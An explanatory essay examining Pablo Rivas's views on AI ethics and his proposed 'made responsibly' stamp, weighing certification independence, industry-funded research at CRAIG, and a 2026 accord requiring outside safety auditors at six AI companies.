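In the 2025 interview, Rivas named fairness, accountability and transparency as the main ethical problems in AI. By fairness he meant that AI should not discriminate by race, gender, income or any other characteristic that matters to society. He added that this depends on the application, because "not everything needs to be fair with respect to gender". He gave no example, but there is good reason to consider a person's sex when estimating their risk of breast cancer, and not when deciding whether to approve their loan.

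In 2021, Rivas gave the example of a young person opening a first bank account. With no credit history to use, the bank's model might deny the applicant credit because of their zip code or gender. Rivas said AI should reflect "the society that we want to be" rather than the present one. By that standard, a model could be unfair even if it predicts repayment correctly.

Accountability means settling who is responsible when AI causes harm. Rivas asked whether it should be the developer, the organization that uses the system, the end user or some combination. He left the question open but considered an answer essential for adoption. If a product carried a stamp, people harmed by it might also blame whoever approved it.

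On transparency, Rivas said people should know why an AI system made a decision, but the average person does not need to know how the system works. For instance, someone refused a loan would need to know that their debts were too high for their income, but would learn nothing useful from the model's parameters. He said that he himself would like to know how the systems work.

He also accepted in 2021 that companies may want to keep their models secret. In that case, he said, consumers should at least know whether the training data included a diverse range of people, whether anyone had considered the consequences, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. This is the closest he has come to describing what a stamp might cover. A company could document all three, but they would not show how well the product works.

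### Applied ethics and human dignity

Rivas does not consider himself an ethics expert in the traditional sense and describes his work as "very, very applied." He has a Master of Divinity from Truett, Baylor's seminary, and began teaching computer ethics soon after finishing it. Questions about AI dominated the course, so he focused on them.

He also connects this work to Baylor's Christian mission. He wants researchers in fields such as computer science, philosophy and theology to study how technology can "enhance rather than diminish human dignity". He said that "profit is good", but that Baylor's students should also learn to consider their moral responsibilities. In Baylor Magazine, he spoke of serving people who lack the means or understanding to defend themselves against new technology.

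Dignity is harder to test than fairness. A hiring tool could treat men and women equally and still reject people in seconds without anyone reading their applications. Some applicants would find that undignified, while others would prefer a quick answer. Rivas has not explained how a company could show that its product respects dignity, and CRAIG's definition of responsible AI (safe, accurate, impartial and accountable) does not mention it.

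### Testing the stamp on a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that decides which job applicants get an interview, and wants to put Rivas's stamp on it. The stamp would need requirements specific enough for a product to fail them. One possible requirement is the four-fifths rule. Under this long-standing US rule of thumb, a hiring process is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

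The table shows made-up results for 100 men and 100 women, with 50 qualified applicants in each group.

| Measure | Men | Women | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants selected | 40 of 100 (40%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | 90% |
| Qualified applicants selected | 36 of 50 (72%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 67% |

The software passes the four-fifths rule but rejects more than half of the qualified women. Whether it deserves a stamp depends on which measure the requirements use. Rivas's view that fairness depends on the application makes this harder, because hiring, lending and medical products would each need their own requirements, and "made responsibly" would mean something different on each.

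A credible stamp also needs an independent assessor. Rivas spoke of companies putting the stamp on their own products but did not say who would check those products. CRAIG's researchers would be a poor choice because companies fund their research and, under his plan, the researchers might have helped fix the product they were judging.

Research on other kinds of certification shows why independence matters. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories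 reduced their pollution.

A stamp with weak requirements can even mislead consumers. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) examines the seals websites display to show they are trustworthy. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. A competitor with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

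The assessor would also have to recheck the software after updates. If a new version selected 40 men but 28 women, the women's rate would fall to 70 percent of the men's, and a stamp based on the old version would be wrong. A useful stamp would therefore name the version tested and expire after a major change.

A New York City law has required something similar since 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law does not set a passing score. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

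The company could instead have its management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the auditor would not have to confirm that this software selects qualified men and women at similar rates.

That certificate could not serve as Rivas's stamp. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for organizations that certify management systems, companies may not put the certification mark on their products, because buyers might think the product itself had passed a test. "Made responsibly" could cause the same confusion, because the phrase literally describes how a company works, but many consumers would probably read it as a promise that the product is safe and fair.

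John Basl, CRAIG's site director at Northeastern, has described a problem in which many employers use the same model and reject the same people. Even a well-designed stamp would miss this problem. It could also make it worse, because if only one hiring tool had a stamp, employers would have a reason to choose that one.

There is no public record of CSEAI or CRAIG issuing a stamp or certifying a product. But Ohio State University lists "Enhance Reputation" among the benefits of CRAIG membership and tells companies that taking part shows their involvement in "responsible, ethical AI". A company can get this benefit by paying its membership fee, without anyone testing its products, so consumers could mistake membership for the kind of approval Rivas had in mind.

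### Outside auditors for six AI companies

The US government is now encouraging outside audits at the companies that build the most advanced AI. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the White House. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

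On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. Each company has until December 31 to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. A company that misses the date faces no penalty. Standards for the companies' internal controls and reviews by their boards follow in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

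This adds the outside assessor missing from Rivas's description, but the companies will hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. The companies will also hire them before the January deadline for the control standards, so the auditors may start work without agreed requirements to check against. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

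The audits also differ in purpose, since they concern the safety of AI models at six large developers, while Rivas wanted to help consumers choose between products. Meta is the only one of the six on CRAIG's member list. Most of the other members are companies such as insurers and carmakers, and the accord doesn't require audits of the AI they use.

### Research that companies pay for and choose

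One objection to Rivas's side-by-side model is that companies may avoid research that could hurt them. A company that screens job applicants with AI has little reason to vote for a study of how many qualified people it turns away, especially if those people could use the results to sue.

CRAIG's rules favor research that members want. In *CRAIG Overview and Mission*, which contains its 2026 request for proposals, the center asks researchers to explain how member companies could use their results. Each project has an industry adviser, partly to "ensure alignment with member priorities". Baylor tells companies that they will help choose projects "aligned with your business needs".

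Studies of other fields suggest this kind of influence is real. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly about health, and found that companies tended to favor research on products and activities they could sell. Internal documents from several industries also showed companies funding topics that supported their legal and political positions.

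There is some evidence from AI as well. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger and colleagues (2020) found that researchers at private companies concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on AI's social and ethical effects. That study covers research done by companies, and university researchers with company funding may have more freedom.

One reply from CRAIG's leaders is that its research is pre-competitive, so no single company can easily steer it toward its own product. This protects less well when all the members share an interest, as employers might in avoiding lawsuits over hiring software.

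Another reply is that academics choose their own methods and follow scholarly standards. Dennis Hirsch, CRAIG's director, says in Ohio State University's *Ohio State Receives Funding for New Center on Responsible AI* that academics bring a "commitment to science and objectivity". Cansu Canca, who directs Northeastern's Responsible AI Practice, told Northeastern Global News that the arrangement removes any doubt about industry influence on the research.

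Canca's claim is too strong. Scholarly standards govern how researchers answer a question, but the members still choose which questions to fund. Good methods may not remove bias from the answers either. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that company-funded studies were 27 percent more likely than others to report that a product worked, although they did about as well on standard measures of quality.

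Basl made a different argument when he told Northeastern Global News that companies have the infrastructure for "the compliance bit", meaning following existing laws, but not for wider problems of responsible AI. For example, a company's lawyers can advise whether a hiring tool is legal but may have no way to study what happens when hundreds of employers use it. Canca added that responsible AI is typically the first thing companies cut from an AI project. On this view, research that companies influence is better than the little research they would do alone.

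This is a good reason for companies to work with philosophers and social scientists, but it does not show that members will vote to fund them. None of the board's first four projects is led by either. Four projects are too few to show that members are avoiding difficult questions, and the topics CRAIG developed with its members include some uncomfortable ones. For instance, the 2026 request covers who should be liable when AI injures someone and what gaps existing regulations leave. If members keep passing over these topics in the next few years, the objection will be much stronger.

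Different members could also help. CRAIG is open to government agencies and nonprofits, which might want research that companies would not choose. A civil rights group could join as an associate, but it would have only one vote, while the current members have at least eleven.

### Present harms and more capable AI

Nearly all of Rivas's public examples are problems that already exist, including biased decisions, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and human trafficking. In 2025 he told *Baylor Line* that what "keeps me up at night" is the effect of AI on students, who may reach university without having developed some thinking skills. On *Baylor Connections*, he described his work on safety, which includes studying how AI systems fail unexpectedly, how "bad actors" exploit them and what safeguards could reduce those risks.

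In the same interview he said, "we're far away from having robots to do all the thinking for us". He was responding to marketing that presents ordinary software as intelligent, so the remark is weak evidence of his view of long-term risks. AI has become much more capable since then, and later in 2025 he told Baylor Line that he felt overwhelmed by how quickly the field was moving.

In these interviews, Rivas focused on present harms and did not discuss whether people could lose control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. That does not mean he dismisses the risk. CRAIG's 2026 request for proposals includes a more closely related topic, "AI Safety and Alignment", which covers whether continuous oversight and stress tests can make AI systems safer. By then Jean Gao had replaced Rivas as Baylor's site director, so the topic is not evidence of his views.
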